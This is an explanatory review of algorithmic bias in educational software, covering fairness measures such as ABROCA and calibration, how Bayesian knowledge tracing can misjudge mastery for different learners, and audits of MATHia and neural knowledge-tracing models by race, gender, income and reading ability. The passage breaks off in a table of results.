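# Algorithmic Bias in Educational Technology and Intelligent Tutoring Systems: Documented Cases by Race, Gender and Income

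## What counts as algorithmic bias in educational software, and how is it measured?

Algorithmic bias in education is the tendency of some educational software to work better for one group of students than for another, or to respond differently to the same work depending on whose it is. It can arise wherever a program produces a judgment about a student. An intelligent tutoring system estimates what a student knows from the student's answers, which researchers call knowledge tracing. The estimate determines which skills the student practices, when practice stops and what the teacher sees as mastered. Detectors use clicks, speech or camera images to infer whether a student is bored, confused, careless or cheating. Automated graders score essays and spoken answers, sometimes in tests that affect university admission. Early-warning systems estimate the chance that a student will fail a course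 or drop out, and a college may use that estimate to choose whom an adviser calls. The newest programs are chatbots that run on large language models, which learn to generate language from huge amounts of text. A chatbot's judgment of a student shows in how hard its explanations are, how much help it includes and how much it praises or criticizes a draft.

*Algorithmic Bias in Education*, a 2022 review by Baker and Hawn, uses the term for cases where a model performs substantially better or worse across mutually exclusive groups. In 1996, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum applied the word "biased" to computer systems that "systematically and unfairly discriminate" against some people in favor of others. Deciding whether a system discriminates unfairly requires a moral judgment about each case, whereas anyone with the predictions, the outcomes and the students' group membership can calculate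 a difference in performance. But a measured difference need not hurt anyone. Baker, Hawn and Lee, in a 2023 chapter for the OECD, point out that whether a skew in performance leads to discrimination depends on how people apply the model's results.

The performance definition also doesn't work well for chatbots. If a chatbot that coaches writing gives two students different comments on the same essay, there is no error rate to compare until someone decides what the right comment was. For such software, the definition must also include different treatment of identical work.

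Baker and Hawn propose a test of non-malleability, under which a category matters for algorithmic bias if neither a teacher nor a software designer can change it. Race, gender, national location, native language, disability, parents' education and socioeconomic status all meet this test. Models of student knowledge may well be less accurate for students who "game" a tutor by clicking through its hints until the answer appears, but Baker and Hawn would not count this as bias because the students chose to defeat the model.

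Research has covered these categories unevenly. Baker and Hawn found that most studies compared students by race or ethnicity, gender, or country. They described only three studies on socioeconomic status. They knew of no studies of bias against transgender or non-binary learners, religious minorities, the children of migrant workers, or speakers of different dialects, although they suspected that dialect explains part of the racial differences in essay scoring. Only one study looked at Indigenous students separately, and it included just 44 among more than 14,000 learners, too few for stable results. Studies also used categories such as "Asian" and "Latino", which group together people with very different histories. Nearly all the work came from researchers in the United States, and Baker and colleagues reported the same concentration in their later chapter.

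### Four kinds of evidence

In an accuracy audit, researchers run a model on the records of real students and compare its predictions with the actual outcomes for each group. This can show that the model errs more often for one group, but not that the errors affected the students, since a teacher may have ignored the predictions.

A test with identical work gives the software the same essay or question each time and changes only the information about the student. It checks whether the software treats students differently, but does not measure accuracy.

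Studies of learning outcomes measure how much students in each group learned while using the software, ideally against a comparison group that didn't use it. Parents and schools care most about this measure, but an unequal result may have little to do with the algorithm. The lessons may suit some students better than others, or some students may lack a quiet room or a working laptop. Baker and Hawn left lesson design out of their review because it is a much broader topic than algorithmic bias.

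Finally, in a simulation, the researcher creates simulated students and runs the algorithm on them. Their true knowledge is known exactly, which is never the case in a real classroom. The results apply to real students only to the extent that the simulated students resemble them.

To find bias, one has to check whether a model's predictions are wrong in different ways for different groups. A gap in average scores does not show this. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) audited knowledge-tracing models on 15.9 million answers from the mathematics platform Eedi. In the test data, students eligible for free school meals or the pupil premium, two British markers of financial disadvantage, got 52.9% of questions right, compared with 60.0% for other students. Even a model that predicted every answer correctly would therefore predict a lower share of right answers for the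 poorer group. The real models predicted success about 11 percentage points less often for these students, and Dang and colleagues caution that part of this gap reflects the true difference in answers.

A weakness of this reasoning is that it depends on the recorded outcomes being accurate. Baker and Hawn give the example of a model that predicts school violence. If schools document and punish behavior by students of one race but overlook the same behavior by students of another, the model can match the records perfectly and still reproduce the prejudice behind them. They regard bias in the outcome labels as the most worrying kind of measurement error because comparing predictions with the labels will not reveal it.

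### The measures, with sixty invented students

Suppose a tutoring program estimates the probability that each of sixty students can add fractions, and every estimate is either 0.8 or 0.2. Students at 0.8 count as having mastered the skill and move on, while those at 0.2 get more exercises. A careful oral exam then establishes who really could add fractions.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
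| Students | 30 | 30 |
| Know the skill | 20 | 10 |
| Know it, and marked "mastered" | 14 | 9 |
| Do not know the skill | 10 | 20 |
| Do not know it, but marked "mastered" | 2 | 8 |
| Base rate | 67% | 33% |
| Share marked "mastered" | 53% | 57% |
| True-positive rate | 70% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 40% |
| AUC | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the trait being predicted, which here is knowing the skill. It differs a lot between the groups.

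Statistical parity requires that a decision be made equally often for each group. This tutor comes close, marking 53% and 57% of the two groups as having mastered fractions, but only because of its mistakes. A tutor that made no errors would mark 67% of group A and 33% of group B, and so fail the test by a wide margin. Gardner, Brooks and Baker (2019), in *Evaluating the Fairness of Predictive Student Models Through Slicing Analysis*, reject parity as a standard for student models for much the same reason. If women really do drop out of an online course more often than men, a model with equal warning rates could not direct extra support to the women who need it. Parity does not measure whether decisions about students are correct, but it is useful in some cases, for instance where a law requires equal admission rates.

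The true-positive rate is the share of students with the skill whom the tutor marks as having mastered it, and the false-positive rate is the share of students without the skill whom it marks the same way. Equalized odds requires both rates to match across groups, and here neither does. In group A, six of the twenty students who can add fractions have to keep practicing. In group B, eight of the twenty who cannot add them move on to harder work.

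Fairness scores alone can't determine which kind of error is worse, because that depends on the decision being made. Baker and colleagues give the example of a dropout warning, where a "positive" is a student at risk. If the true-positive rate (also called recall) is 20% lower for a disadvantaged group, many students in that group who need help never get it. If precision is lower instead, more of the flagged students were never at risk, leading to unnecessary meetings.

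Calibration concerns the probabilities themselves. Among students to whom the tutor gives 0.8, about 80% should turn out to know the skill, in each group separately. In group A, 14 of the 16 such students know it, or 88%. In group B it is 9 of 17, or 53%. A teacher who reads "0.8" on the dashboard would be roughly right about a student from group A and badly misled about one from group B. (When base rates differ, no imperfect model can satisfy calibration and equal error rates together.)

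Unlike the true-positive rate, the false-positive rate and the share marked "mastered", the AUC ("area under the curve") does not depend on where the cut-off is set. Within a group, it is the probability that the model gives a higher number to a randomly chosen student who knows the skill than to a randomly chosen student who does not, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The curve is the ROC curve, which plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the cut-off moves from strict to lenient. In the invented class, the AUC is 0.75 for both groups, so an auditor who checked only the AUC would report that the tutor treats them equally.

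This is the situation for which Gardner and colleagues devised ABROCA, the absolute between-ROC area. When two groups' curves cross, the model separates students better for one group at strict cut-offs and better for the other at lenient ones. Subtracting one AUC from the other lets these differences cancel. ABROCA adds them up instead:

ABROCA = ∫₀¹ |ROC_A(x) − ROC_B(x)| dx

Here ROC_A(x) is group A's true-positive rate at the cut-off where its false-positive rate is x, and ROC_B(x) is the same for group B. In the invented class, group A's curve lies above group B's until x reaches one third, then runs below it. The two regions between the curves each have an area of about 0.042, so the ABROCA is 0.083 even though the AUCs are identical.

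Gardner and colleagues found crossing curves in a dropout model for one online business course, where the curves for men and women met at only four points. Someone who checked equalized odds at one of those points would have found nothing wrong, although the curves were well apart over much of the rest of the range.

ABROCA has no sign, so it does not show which group the model performs worse for. Gardner and colleagues also note that a developer can drive it to zero by adding random noise to the predictions for one of the groups, which makes the model more equal by making it worse. It is best read alongside each group's AUC. Tutoring systems pose a further problem because researchers cannot observe whether a student knows a skill. Audits of knowledge tracing therefore usually check how well the model predicts the student's next answer, which is related to the mastery decision but not the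 same.

### Matched-profile audits

All of these measures except statistical parity require a record of the truth, which usually does not exist for a chatbot's feedback. A matched-profile audit does not need one. The auditor submits the same essay or request for help several times, changing only the description of the student. Versions might differ in the student's first name, or in a line stating that the writer is Black, white or from a low-income family, and one version has no description. The auditor repeats this over many essays and compares the replies by grade, length, amount of praise, difficulty of vocabulary or other relevant features. This tests whether the output would change if only the student's sensitive attribute changed, an idea that Borchers and Baker (2024), in *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, list under causal notions of fairness.

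Chatbots can answer the same message differently, so a careful auditor also submits identical profiles twice to measure how much the replies vary by chance. Differences in replies to different profiles count as evidence of bias only if they exceed that variation.

A matched-profile audit uses the same essays for every group, so a consistent difference in the system's replies must come from the description of the student rather than the quality of the writing. But students do not normally tell a writing coach their race, so an audit that states it shows how the system can behave, not how often it behaves that way in ordinary use. Names are a more natural cue, but a first name can suggest age, religion and social class as well as race. The audit also cannot detect bias that enters through the work itself. It would miss a grader that marks down the grammar of a dialect, for example, because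 the dialect in the essay never varies. When two replies differ, the audit does not show which would have helped the student more.

### How chance produces apparent bias

The ABROCA of 0.083 in the invented class is weak evidence of bias, because with sixty students one should expect a value close to that even from an unbiased tutor.

Borchers and Baker showed by simulation that ABROCA can indicate bias where none exists. They generated data for two groups so that a model would be equally accurate for both, with an AUC of 0.8. They then trained a simple model on 80% of the data and computed ABROCA on the remaining 20%, repeating this a thousand times for each sample size. The median ABROCA was 0.08 with 100 students in the test set, 0.04 with 500 and 0.03 with 1,000. At 100 students, even the bottom of the 95% range was 0.03, so a researcher who read that range in the usual way would confidently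 but wrongly conclude that the model was biased.

ABROCA is inflated in small samples because its formula takes the absolute value of the gap between two ROC curves, so random differences between the curves add area whichever curve is higher. An ordinary difference between AUCs can be positive or negative, so its errors average out over many studies, but ABROCA can only err upward when the true value is zero. The inflation was worse when one group made up 90% of the students or one outcome made up 90% of the cases, and worst when both held. Both conditions are common in education, where few students drop out and minority groups are small.

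The same ABROCA value can mean different things depending on the size of the test set. Across 44 online courses, Gardner and colleagues reported average values between 0.018 and 0.035 for their five models. Chance could easily produce such values in a test set of 1,000 students, but it is a much weaker explanation here because their test data averaged about 25,000 students per course.

A follow-up paper, *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (Borchers, 2025), describes a permutation test for whether chance could explain the gap. The test keeps every student's prediction and true outcome, shuffles the group labels at random, and recalculates ABROCA, repeating this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffled datasets whose ABROCA exceeds the real one. If that share is below 5%, chance alone is an unlikely source of the gap. Gardner and colleagues had expected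 significance tests to follow from the well-understood statistics of ROC curves. Borchers tried to fit ABROCA to the normal, t, F and Weibull distributions, but none matched, so the test uses shuffling instead of a formula.

The test guards against false alarms but does much less to prevent the opposite mistake, missing a real bias. Borchers estimated how often it would detect a true difference, with 80% as the usual target. For two equally large groups whose AUCs truly differed by 0.1, a large difference, reaching that target took about 1,000 test cases. For a difference of 0.05, it often took well over 2,000. When groups or outcomes were split 90 to 10, the chance of detecting even the larger difference stayed low with 2,000 cases. Test sets in higher education research rarely exceed that size, so many published findings of "no bias" may show only that the study was too small to detect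 any.

Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi (2026), in *Beyond “Biased or Not”*, argue that small groups can make audits unreliable, whatever the measure. They simulated a classifier that got 10% of cases wrong in every group and compared a group of 10 students with 990 others. The difference in false-positive rates ranged from −0.115 to 0.188 across the middle 90% of runs. A single study could therefore have reported bias for or against the small group when there was none. They cite one audit of knowledge tracing that compared four Native American students with 831 white students.

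Choi and colleagues recommend reporting a range for the gap between groups instead of a single number. For measures like the AUC, they suggest the bootstrap, which draws a new sample of the same size from the existing students, with replacement, so that some students appear more than once and others not at all. The gap is recomputed for each of thousands of such samples, and the spread of the results indicates how much it might have varied with a different intake of students. They tested this on a model that predicted graduation, using records of 3,630 university students. The AUC was 0.032 higher for women than for men, and after 10,000 resamples the 95% interval for that gap ran from −0.004 to 0.069. The data are therefore consistent both with a model that is equally accurate for men and women and with one that is a good deal less accurate for men. Choi and colleagues prefer intervals to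 p-values because readers too easily take a non-significant p-value as proof of fairness.

They also recommend the bootstrap when no more data is available. That seems right for showing uncertainty, but it cannot supply the variety a small sample lacks, because resampling four students a thousand times only repeats data from those four.

ABROCA is never negative, so its bootstrap interval will almost always exclude zero, and this is not evidence of a difference between groups. Dang and colleagues even found intervals that lay entirely above the measured value. In one comparison of students from poorer and middling neighborhoods, ABROCA was 0.004 and the interval ran from 0.005 to 0.016. They used permutation tests to judge significance and the bootstrap to show precision. In both, they resampled or shuffled whole students rather than single answers, because answers from the same student are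 not independent. Their audit involved 44 tests, of which about two would be significant at the 5% level by chance alone, so they also corrected for multiple testing. After the correction, several apparent findings were no longer significant, including every age difference in their university dataset.

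## How can a tutor that never sees race, gender or income treat groups unequally?

A tutoring system that uses knowledge tracing needs only a student's right and wrong answers to estimate what the student knows. It can still treat groups unequally, because the estimate relies on a few numbers that describe how students learn and make mistakes, and numbers that suit one group may not suit another.

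This is easiest to see in Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT), the classic method, because each number in the model has a plain meaning. *Knowledge tracing* (Corbett and Anderson, 1994) introduced BKT, and *StanBKT* (Pradhan, Pei and colleagues, 2026) describes it as still one of the most widely used student models. Newer neural networks often predict answers better, but their internal numbers are hard to interpret.

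### How Bayesian knowledge tracing works

For each skill, such as adding fractions, BKT treats a student as either knowing it or not knowing it. Four parameters describe the skill:

- The prior, L₀, is the probability that a student knows the skill before the first exercise.
- The learning rate, T, is the probability that a student who does not know the skill learns it during one exercise.
- The slip rate, S, is the probability of a wrong answer from a student who knows the skill.
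- The guess rate, G, is the probability of a right answer from a student who does not.

Developers usually estimate these from earlier students' recorded answers. In the classic version, a student who has learned a skill never forgets it.

After each answer, the program revises its current estimate L with Bayes' rule:

After a right answer: L(1 − S) / [L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G]

After a wrong answer: LS / [LS + (1 − L)(1 − G)]

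The top of each fraction is the probability that the student knows the skill and gives this answer. The bottom is the total probability of this answer, with or without the skill. The program then adds T times the probability that the student still lacked the skill, to account for the chance that the student learned it from the exercise. Practice ends when the estimate passes a threshold, typically 0.95.

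With a prior of 0.3, a learning rate of 0.1, a slip rate of 0.1 and a guess rate of 0.2, Bayes' rule gives an estimate of 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14), or 0.66, after a right first answer, and the learning step raises this to 0.69. A second right answer brings the estimate to 0.92 and a third to 0.98, which ends practice. If the second answer is wrong instead, the estimate falls from 0.69 to its starting value of 0.30.

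The log does not record why an answer was wrong. Suppose the second exercise is a word problem and the student is still learning English. The student misreads such problems so often that the real chance of a slip is 30%, not the 10% the tutor assumes. With the correct rate for that answer, the estimate would be 0.51 instead of 0.30. (It would be 0.46 if the first exercise was a word problem too.) The student needs three right answers in a row to pass the threshold from 0.30 but only two from 0.51, so the tutor assigns needless practice.

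This adds up over a course. A student who knows a skill from the start has a 73% chance of clearing it in the minimum three exercises if they slip 10% of the time, but only a 34% chance if they slip 30% of the time.

### When practice stops too early

The opposite error, moving a student on too early, is probably worse for learning because the student may never come back to the missed skill. Corbett and Anderson noticed this error when they first tried the method. Their parameters were averages over many students, so above-average students got more exercises than they needed. Below-average students got more exercises than above-average students but still too few, and they did worse on the test than the model predicted.

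Doroudi and Brunskill (2019), in *Fairer but Not Fair Enough*, called an outcome equitable if students from different backgrounds end up with the same knowledge, even if some need longer to get there. Their evidence comes from simulating two kinds of student who differed only in how fast they learned. Fast learners had a 30% chance of learning the skill at each exercise, so they needed about 3 exercises on average. Slow learners had a 5% chance and needed about 20. All the students started without the skill and had slip and guess rates of 20%.

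Doroudi and Brunskill then fitted a single BKT model to the answers of 200 such students, a random mix of slow and fast learners, who did 20 exercises each. The fitted learning rate was 0.096, which is too low for the fast learners and almost double the true rate for the slow ones. After four right answers in a row, the fitted parameters give an estimate of 0.97, and the tutor ends practice. The slow learners' own parameters give only 0.84 for the same answers, so the tutor should ask for a fifth.

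In the main experiment, 5,000 slow and 5,000 fast learners practiced until the tutor stopped them. The table shows how many finished without learning the skill and how many unnecessary exercises the others did.

| Rule for ending practice | Slow learners without the skill | Fast learners without the skill | Extra exercises, slow | Extra exercises, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BKT, one model for everyone | 5.5% | 0.3% | 5.0 | 5.1 |
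| BKT, each group's true parameters | 3.0% | 2.0% | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| Three right answers in a row | 10.3% | 0.9% | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Five right answers in a row | 0.4% | 0.02% | 9.9 | 9.8 |

Doroudi and Brunskill identify fitting one model to a mixed population as one of two causes of inequity. Using separate parameters for each kind of learner nearly closed the gap. A stricter rule also closed it, but led to about twice as much unnecessary practice. The rule of three right answers in a row, which the tutoring platform ASSISTments has used, contains no statistical model, but it also applies one standard to everyone and did worse than BKT.

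A gap of five percentage points on one skill can add up over a course. If a course had 20 unrelated skills and each behaved like this one, about two thirds of the slow learners would miss at least one skill, compared with 6% of the fast learners. The harm could be greater when later skills depend on earlier ones.

Even so, BKT was far fairer than giving everyone the same amount of practice. A fixed number of exercises leaves many slow learners without the skill unless the number is so large that fast learners waste most of their time. To shrink the gap to BKT's level with a fixed number, a teacher would have to assign so many exercises that students who learned the skill did about 46 more than they needed, compared with about 5 under BKT. A school that replaced a biased tutor with the same worksheet for everyone could easily make things worse.

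The other cause is a model with the wrong picture of learning. In BKT, a student learns a skill all at once. Doroudi and Brunskill also simulated students who improved a little with every exercise, following a common alternative called the additive factor model. In its simplest form, the probability of a right answer on exercise i is

P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ + γi)))

where θ is the student's ability and γ the learning rate. Slow learners had a γ of 0.05 and fast learners 0.1. When Doroudi and Brunskill fitted BKT to these students' answers, the slip rate came out above 0.4. An all-or-nothing model can only account for half-learned skills by treating the students as knowing the skill and slipping constantly.

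The tutor then ended practice much too soon. When it judged a skill mastered, slow learners had a 49% chance of answering the next exercise correctly, and fast learners had a 60% chance. Using separate BKT models for the two groups did not help this time, as the chances were 45% and 56%, the same gap of 11 points. A tutor that used the additive factor model and estimated each student's ability and learning rate during practice brought both groups to about 96%. It also worked for the all-or-nothing learners of the first experiment. Only 0.2% of the slow ones finished without learning the skill, but they did 19 unnecessary exercises on average, twice as many as the fast ones.

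Some evidence from real students fits this. Doroudi and Brunskill recount that Corbett and Anderson later adjusted the parameters to each student, but weaker students still tended to score lower on the final test, even though the model estimated that nearly everyone had reached mastery. Khan Academy, an online learning platform, found a similar pattern when it required ten right answers in a row. Students who took longer to reach ten were more likely to get the next question wrong.

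### Are there slow and fast learners?

Doroudi and Brunskill assumed in their simulations that students learn at different speeds. They suggest that slow learners could represent students from poor families who have had less access to good teaching, but they did not simulate any actual demographic group, and it would take data from real students to show whether the comparison holds.

In 2023 Kenneth Koedinger and colleagues reported that learning rates hardly differ between students. They analyzed 27 datasets from tutoring systems, online courses and educational games. A student at the 25th percentile of starting knowledge needed about 13 exercises to reach 80% accuracy on a typical skill, and one at the 75th percentile needed about 4. Students at the 25th and 75th percentiles of learning rate needed about 8 and 7. Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali (2024), in *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity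 in Student Learning Rate"*, found the same pattern among more than 15,000 users of MATHia, the mathematics tutor made by their employer, Carnegie Learning.

This result is less secure than it first appeared. In *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026) refitted the same statistical model to 26 of the 27 datasets, using only each student's first ten attempts at each skill. The estimated spread in starting knowledge barely changed, but the spread in learning rates rose by a median of 118%. Mastery-based tutors stop giving exercises to students who do well, so the amount of practice in such data is not random, and an analyst's choice of which attempts to include affects how different the students seem.

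A sixfold difference in learning rate still looks extreme, so the simulations are better evidence for the direction of the error than for its size. A shared model also errs in the same direction if students differ mainly in what they know at the start. In the worked example, three right answers raised the estimate from 0.3 to 0.98. For a student whose true prior was 0.1, the same answers justify an estimate of only 0.945, just short of mastery. This error is smaller than the one from a wrong learning rate because each further answer reduces the influence of the prior.

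### Equal accuracy and unequal teaching

Comparing how well the model predicts answers in each group does not always reveal such problems. Tschiatschek, Knobelsdorf and Singla (2022), in *Equity and Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, built a case where this check fails. By their standard, an equitable tutor teaches every student all the skills in the fewest possible exercises. This is stricter than Doroudi and Brunskill's standard because it also counts wasted time as a harm. No real tutor can fully meet this standard, because the tutor would have to know how each student learns before the first exercise.

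Tschiatschek and colleagues simulated 400 students, split evenly into two groups, who had to learn 20 skills. Group 1 had a learning rate of 0.1 and guessed right 40% of the time, while Group 2 had a learning rate of 0.3 and guessed right 20% of the time. They compared two versions of a Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT) tutor with a threshold of 0.95. One used each group's true parameters, and the other used a single set of parameters, chosen to make the AUC almost the same for both groups.

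| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True parameters: AUC | 0.739 | 0.671 |
| True parameters: skills learned | 96.1% | 96.4% |
| True parameters: exercises done | 308 | 105 |
| Single model: AUC | 0.672 | 0.673 |
| Single model: skills learned | 28.7% | 74.7% |
| Single model: exercises done | 61 | 64 |

The single model looks fair and the true parameters look biased when judged by AUC, but the reverse is true when they are judged by what students learned. The single model equalized AUC across groups by predicting group 1's answers less well, much like adding noise to one group's predictions to lower ABROCA.

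AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, but the decision to end practice depends on their size. The single model had a learning rate of 0.65, far above the true rate for either group. At that rate, the estimated probability that a student has the skill is 0.65 after the first exercise, whether the answer is right or wrong, and one right answer after that raises it to 0.97. Students therefore got about three exercises per skill. In group 1, where students without the skill guessed right 40% of the time, a lucky guess was often enough to end practice.

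Tschiatschek and colleagues picked these parameters to make their point, so the example shows that teaching can be very unequal even when AUC is equal, but not that this is common. But ordinary fitting can also produce odd parameters. Pradhan and colleagues note that in BKT, quite different parameter values may explain the same answers equally well, and two such sets of values could end practice at different times.

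They proposed a tutor that starts with several possible sets of parameters, works out from each student's answers which set is most plausible, and weights its estimates accordingly. They tested it on Doroudi and Brunskill's slow and fast learners. It did no better than the model fitted to everyone when there was only one skill to teach. With 20 skills, it had more evidence about each student, and both kinds of learner acquired about 97% of the skills in close to the number of exercises that the true parameters required. The tutor never saw a group label, but its starting sets included the true parameters of both kinds of learner, which is a considerable advantage over any real tutor.

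### Data, labels, proxies and missing skills

So far the trouble has come from the model's parameters or its picture of learning. Bias can also come from what developers feed into a predictive system. (Chatbots have a further possible source, the stereotypes in the text they learn from.)

One cause is training data that leaves some students out. Baker and Hawn observe that a model trained only on upper-middle-class suburban children may happen to work for poorer children in cities, but there is no basis for expecting it to. Some students are more likely to be missing than others, because some urban school districts restrict research heavily, remote rural schools are expensive to visit, and some poor schools lack good data systems. Simulations by Tschiatschek and colleagues give an idea of what could happen when a group is missing entirely. Slow learners taught with parameters that described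 only fast learners acquired 64% of 20 skills. Getting them to 95% required raising the threshold to 0.998, and the fast learners then did about 175 exercises instead of 121.

Human labels are another source of bias. To build a program that detects emotions, people first mark recordings of students as bored, confused or happy. Baker and Hawn cite a study by Okur and colleagues in which American coders systematically misread the facial expressions of Turkish students. A detector trained on such labels would reproduce the coders' mistakes. BKT is less exposed to this problem because the program itself usually marks each answer right or wrong.

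A tutor can also treat groups unequally through proxies, which are variables that carry information about race, gender or income without recording it directly. Suppose a tutor sets each student's prior from past results at the student's school, 0.3 at one school and 0.1 at another in a poorer area. Two students, one from each school, each give three right answers. The first student's estimate reaches 0.98 and she moves on, while the second's reaches 0.945 and he gets another exercise. The tutor has treated identical work differently, using school as a proxy for income. But if the priors are correct averages for the two schools, the estimates are also better calibrated than they would be with a single prior. A developer has to choose between treating the same answers alike and using everything that improves the estimate, and I don't expect better data to remove that choice.

 

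Students' answers still contain information about their group after developers remove the obvious proxies. In *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It*, Hounzinhin, Ratnani and El Akri (2026) studied what happens when developers erase from a learned model of students the signal that distinguishes two groups. The groups in their data differed in how much they knew, so this signal was largely the same one that predicted a student's next answer. Erasing it makes the predictions too high, on average, for the group that is behind. A tutor that relies on those predictions then ends practice too early for the students who most need it.

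Finally, a model may leave out a skill that the exercises require. The student who misread the word problem lacked some English, but BKT tracked only fractions, so it counted the wrong answer against that skill. Reading is the obvious candidate for a missing skill in mathematics software, and Dang and colleagues cite an audit of a commercial tutor in which bias between reading-ability groups was small overall but large on particular skills. *Estimating abilities with an Elo-informed growth model* (2024) explains that the classic model uses the same slip, guess and learning probabilities for all students and treats all exercises on a skill as equally difficult, so it cannot account for harder or easier wording. Adding more weak readers to the training data would not solve this, because it would raise the fitted slip rate for everyone. The tutor would then give too little weight to wrong answers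 from strong readers who lack the skill being taught.

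## Do tutoring systems judge mastery less accurately for some groups?

Simulations show how a tutor might misjudge one group of students, but testing whether tutors do this requires real students' records. Researchers have used such records to audit BKT, mostly in American mathematics classes, and neural networks, mostly on a large British dataset. Nearly all of these audits measure how accurately a model predicts a student's next answer, not how accurately it judges mastery. They found almost no difference in accuracy by race, gender or income in one American school district, and a small but consistent difference by income in the British data.

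### Race, gender and income in MATHia

The most reassuring result comes from MATHia, Carnegie Learning's mathematics tutor, which uses BKT to decide when students have practiced enough. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias on Bayesian Knowledge Tracing and Carelessness Detectors* (Zambrano, Zhang and Baker, 2024) covered 5,856 students at 12 middle and high schools in a small northeastern city. About 61% of the students were African American, 18% Hispanic and 14% white, and the district classed 72% as economically disadvantaged. The average student solved 1,425 problem steps over the school year, so the study had plenty of data per student.

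Zambrano and colleagues fitted one BKT model per skill, without demographic information, and tested the models on students left out of the fitting. The AUC was 0.782 overall and hardly varied across groups.

| Group | AUC | Compared with | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economically disadvantaged | 0.783 | Not disadvantaged | 0.779 |
| Female | 0.783 | Male | 0.782 |
| English learners | 0.790 | Other students | 0.780 |
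| Special needs | 0.788 | Other students | 0.781 |
| African American | 0.783 | White | 0.780 |
| Hispanic | 0.785 | White | 0.780 |
| Asian | 0.769 | White | 0.780 |

The differences mostly favored the groups one would expect bias to harm. Combining categories, such as Hispanic girls or African American English learners, widened the gap between the best- and worst-predicted groups, both of which were small, to 0.033. The result is reliable for groups of a thousand or more students but means little for the 14 Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander students.

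Zambrano and colleagues also tested a detector of carelessness, meaning wrong answers from students who know the skill. Its training labels come from BKT, and a wrong answer is labeled as probably careless if the student already seemed to know the skill and then got the next two questions right. The detector is a second model that predicts these labels from earlier behavior, such as response times and hint requests, so it can work while the student is still practicing. The correlation between prediction and label was 0.84 overall and between 0.83 and 0.85 in every group. It fell by no more than 0.02 when the researchers left a whole group out of the training data. This is weaker evidence of fairness than the BKT result, because if the BKT labels wrongly counted one group's lack of knowledge as carelessness, the detector would reproduce that error and its predictions would still correlate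 well with the labels.

MATHia may be a favorable case. Carnegie Learning has used BKT for more than two decades and has rewritten exercises where the model predicted students' answers badly. All the students also attended schools in one district, with much the same curriculum and teaching. Zambrano and colleagues suggest that both factors might explain their result, and they do not assume that it would hold elsewhere. Dang and colleagues cite another study that made BKT fairer by adding students' response times, which implies that plain BKT was less fair on that study's data.

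The audit also relied on AUC, so it could not show whether the model rated one group's students too highly overall.

### Weaker readers in MATHia

In *Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing for Math Learners of Different Reading Ability*, Stinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) audited the size of the predictions and found this kind of problem. They used MATHia records from 8,549 students over two school years to compare weaker readers with everyone else, and fitted BKT to the 50 skills that the most students had completed in each year.

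The overall error was nearly the same size for both groups, but the errors ran in opposite directions. Stinar and colleagues measured the size as root mean square error, roughly the typical distance between the predicted probability and the actual result. It was about 0.39 in both years, and the groups differed by no more than 0.003, which chance could easily explain.

| | Weaker readers | Other students | Gap |
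|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22: first answers that were right | 68.7% | 77.6% | 8.9 points |
| 2021–22: average prediction | 70.8% | 75.2% | 4.4 points |
| 2022–23: first answers that were right | 67.3% | 74.8% | 7.5 points |
| 2022–23: average prediction | 67.9% | 73.3% | 5.4 points |

In both years the model overestimated mastery for weaker readers and underestimated it for the rest. Such errors are expected when a model fits a single set of parameters to a mixed population, and they leave weaker readers with too little practice.

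Stinar and colleagues put more weight on the statistical parity result, which showed bias against weaker readers on 36 of the 50 skills. On those skills, the model predicted mastery less often for weaker readers. The gap was 26 percentage points on "apply exponent" and 17.5 on "identifying units", but only 7 or 8 across all skills combined.

The count of 36 is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because weaker readers did answer fewer questions correctly. A second measure, which averages the differences in true-positive and false-positive rates, flagged 34 skills. This measure accounts for students' actual answers, but even a well-calibrated model will usually produce lower values of both rates for a group that knows less. Without the actual success rates on exponents, we can't tell how much of the 26-point gap is error. The fairest result was for "geometric transform", with a gap of less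 than one point, but the model's AUC on that skill was only 0.512. It could barely tell students apart, so it was unlikely to treat the groups differently.

The skill results show that an average over a whole course can hide large differences between topics. Stinar and colleagues suggest that some skills depend more on reading, or on vocabulary that mathematics lessons don't teach. This explanation is plausible for identifying units, but less obviously so for applying an exponent.

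Reading ability is also a poor stand-in for income or language background. MATHia does not test reading, so Stinar and colleagues estimated it from students' first attempts, number of tries, feedback messages and hint requests in the introductory lesson. They used an existing model to predict results on a state English test from these data, and labeled the lowest quarter of each grade "emerging readers". That quarter can include students who are learning English, students with learning disabilities and native speakers who read badly, all of whom may need different help. In a district like the one Zambrano and colleagues studied, where 72% of students are disadvantaged, a label that covers a quarter of students would apply to at most about a third of the disadvantaged ones. Because the estimate comes from behavior in mathematics software, a fluent reader who is weak at mathematics or new to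 the program could easily get the label too.

### Neural networks and free school meals

Dang and colleagues write that neural networks have replaced BKT in practice, while Zambrano and colleagues call BKT the most used model in real tutoring systems. In either case, the networks had received much less scrutiny. Dang and colleagues audited four of them:

- DKT processes a student's answers in order and updates a running summary after each one.
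- DKVMN keeps a separate memory for each of a set of underlying concepts.
- SAKT compares the next exercise with all the earlier ones and gives more weight to those that are most relevant.
- AKT works in a similar way to SAKT, but also estimates how difficult each individual question is.

Dang and colleagues trained all four on two datasets. The Eedi dataset contains answers from 118,971 students to 27,613 multiple-choice mathematics questions covering 296 skills. OULAD contains 166,875 assignments submitted by 19,822 students at the Open University, a British distance-learning university. The researchers counted an assignment as "correct" if it scored at least 70 out of 100. Results on OULAD are therefore more relevant to predicting grades than to how a tutor chooses the next exercise.

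| Data and comparison | ABROCA | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Eedi: eligible for free school meals or not | 0.018–0.023 | Less accurate for eligible students in all four models |
| Eedi: male or female | 0.002–0.004 | No clear difference, except a tiny one in AKT |
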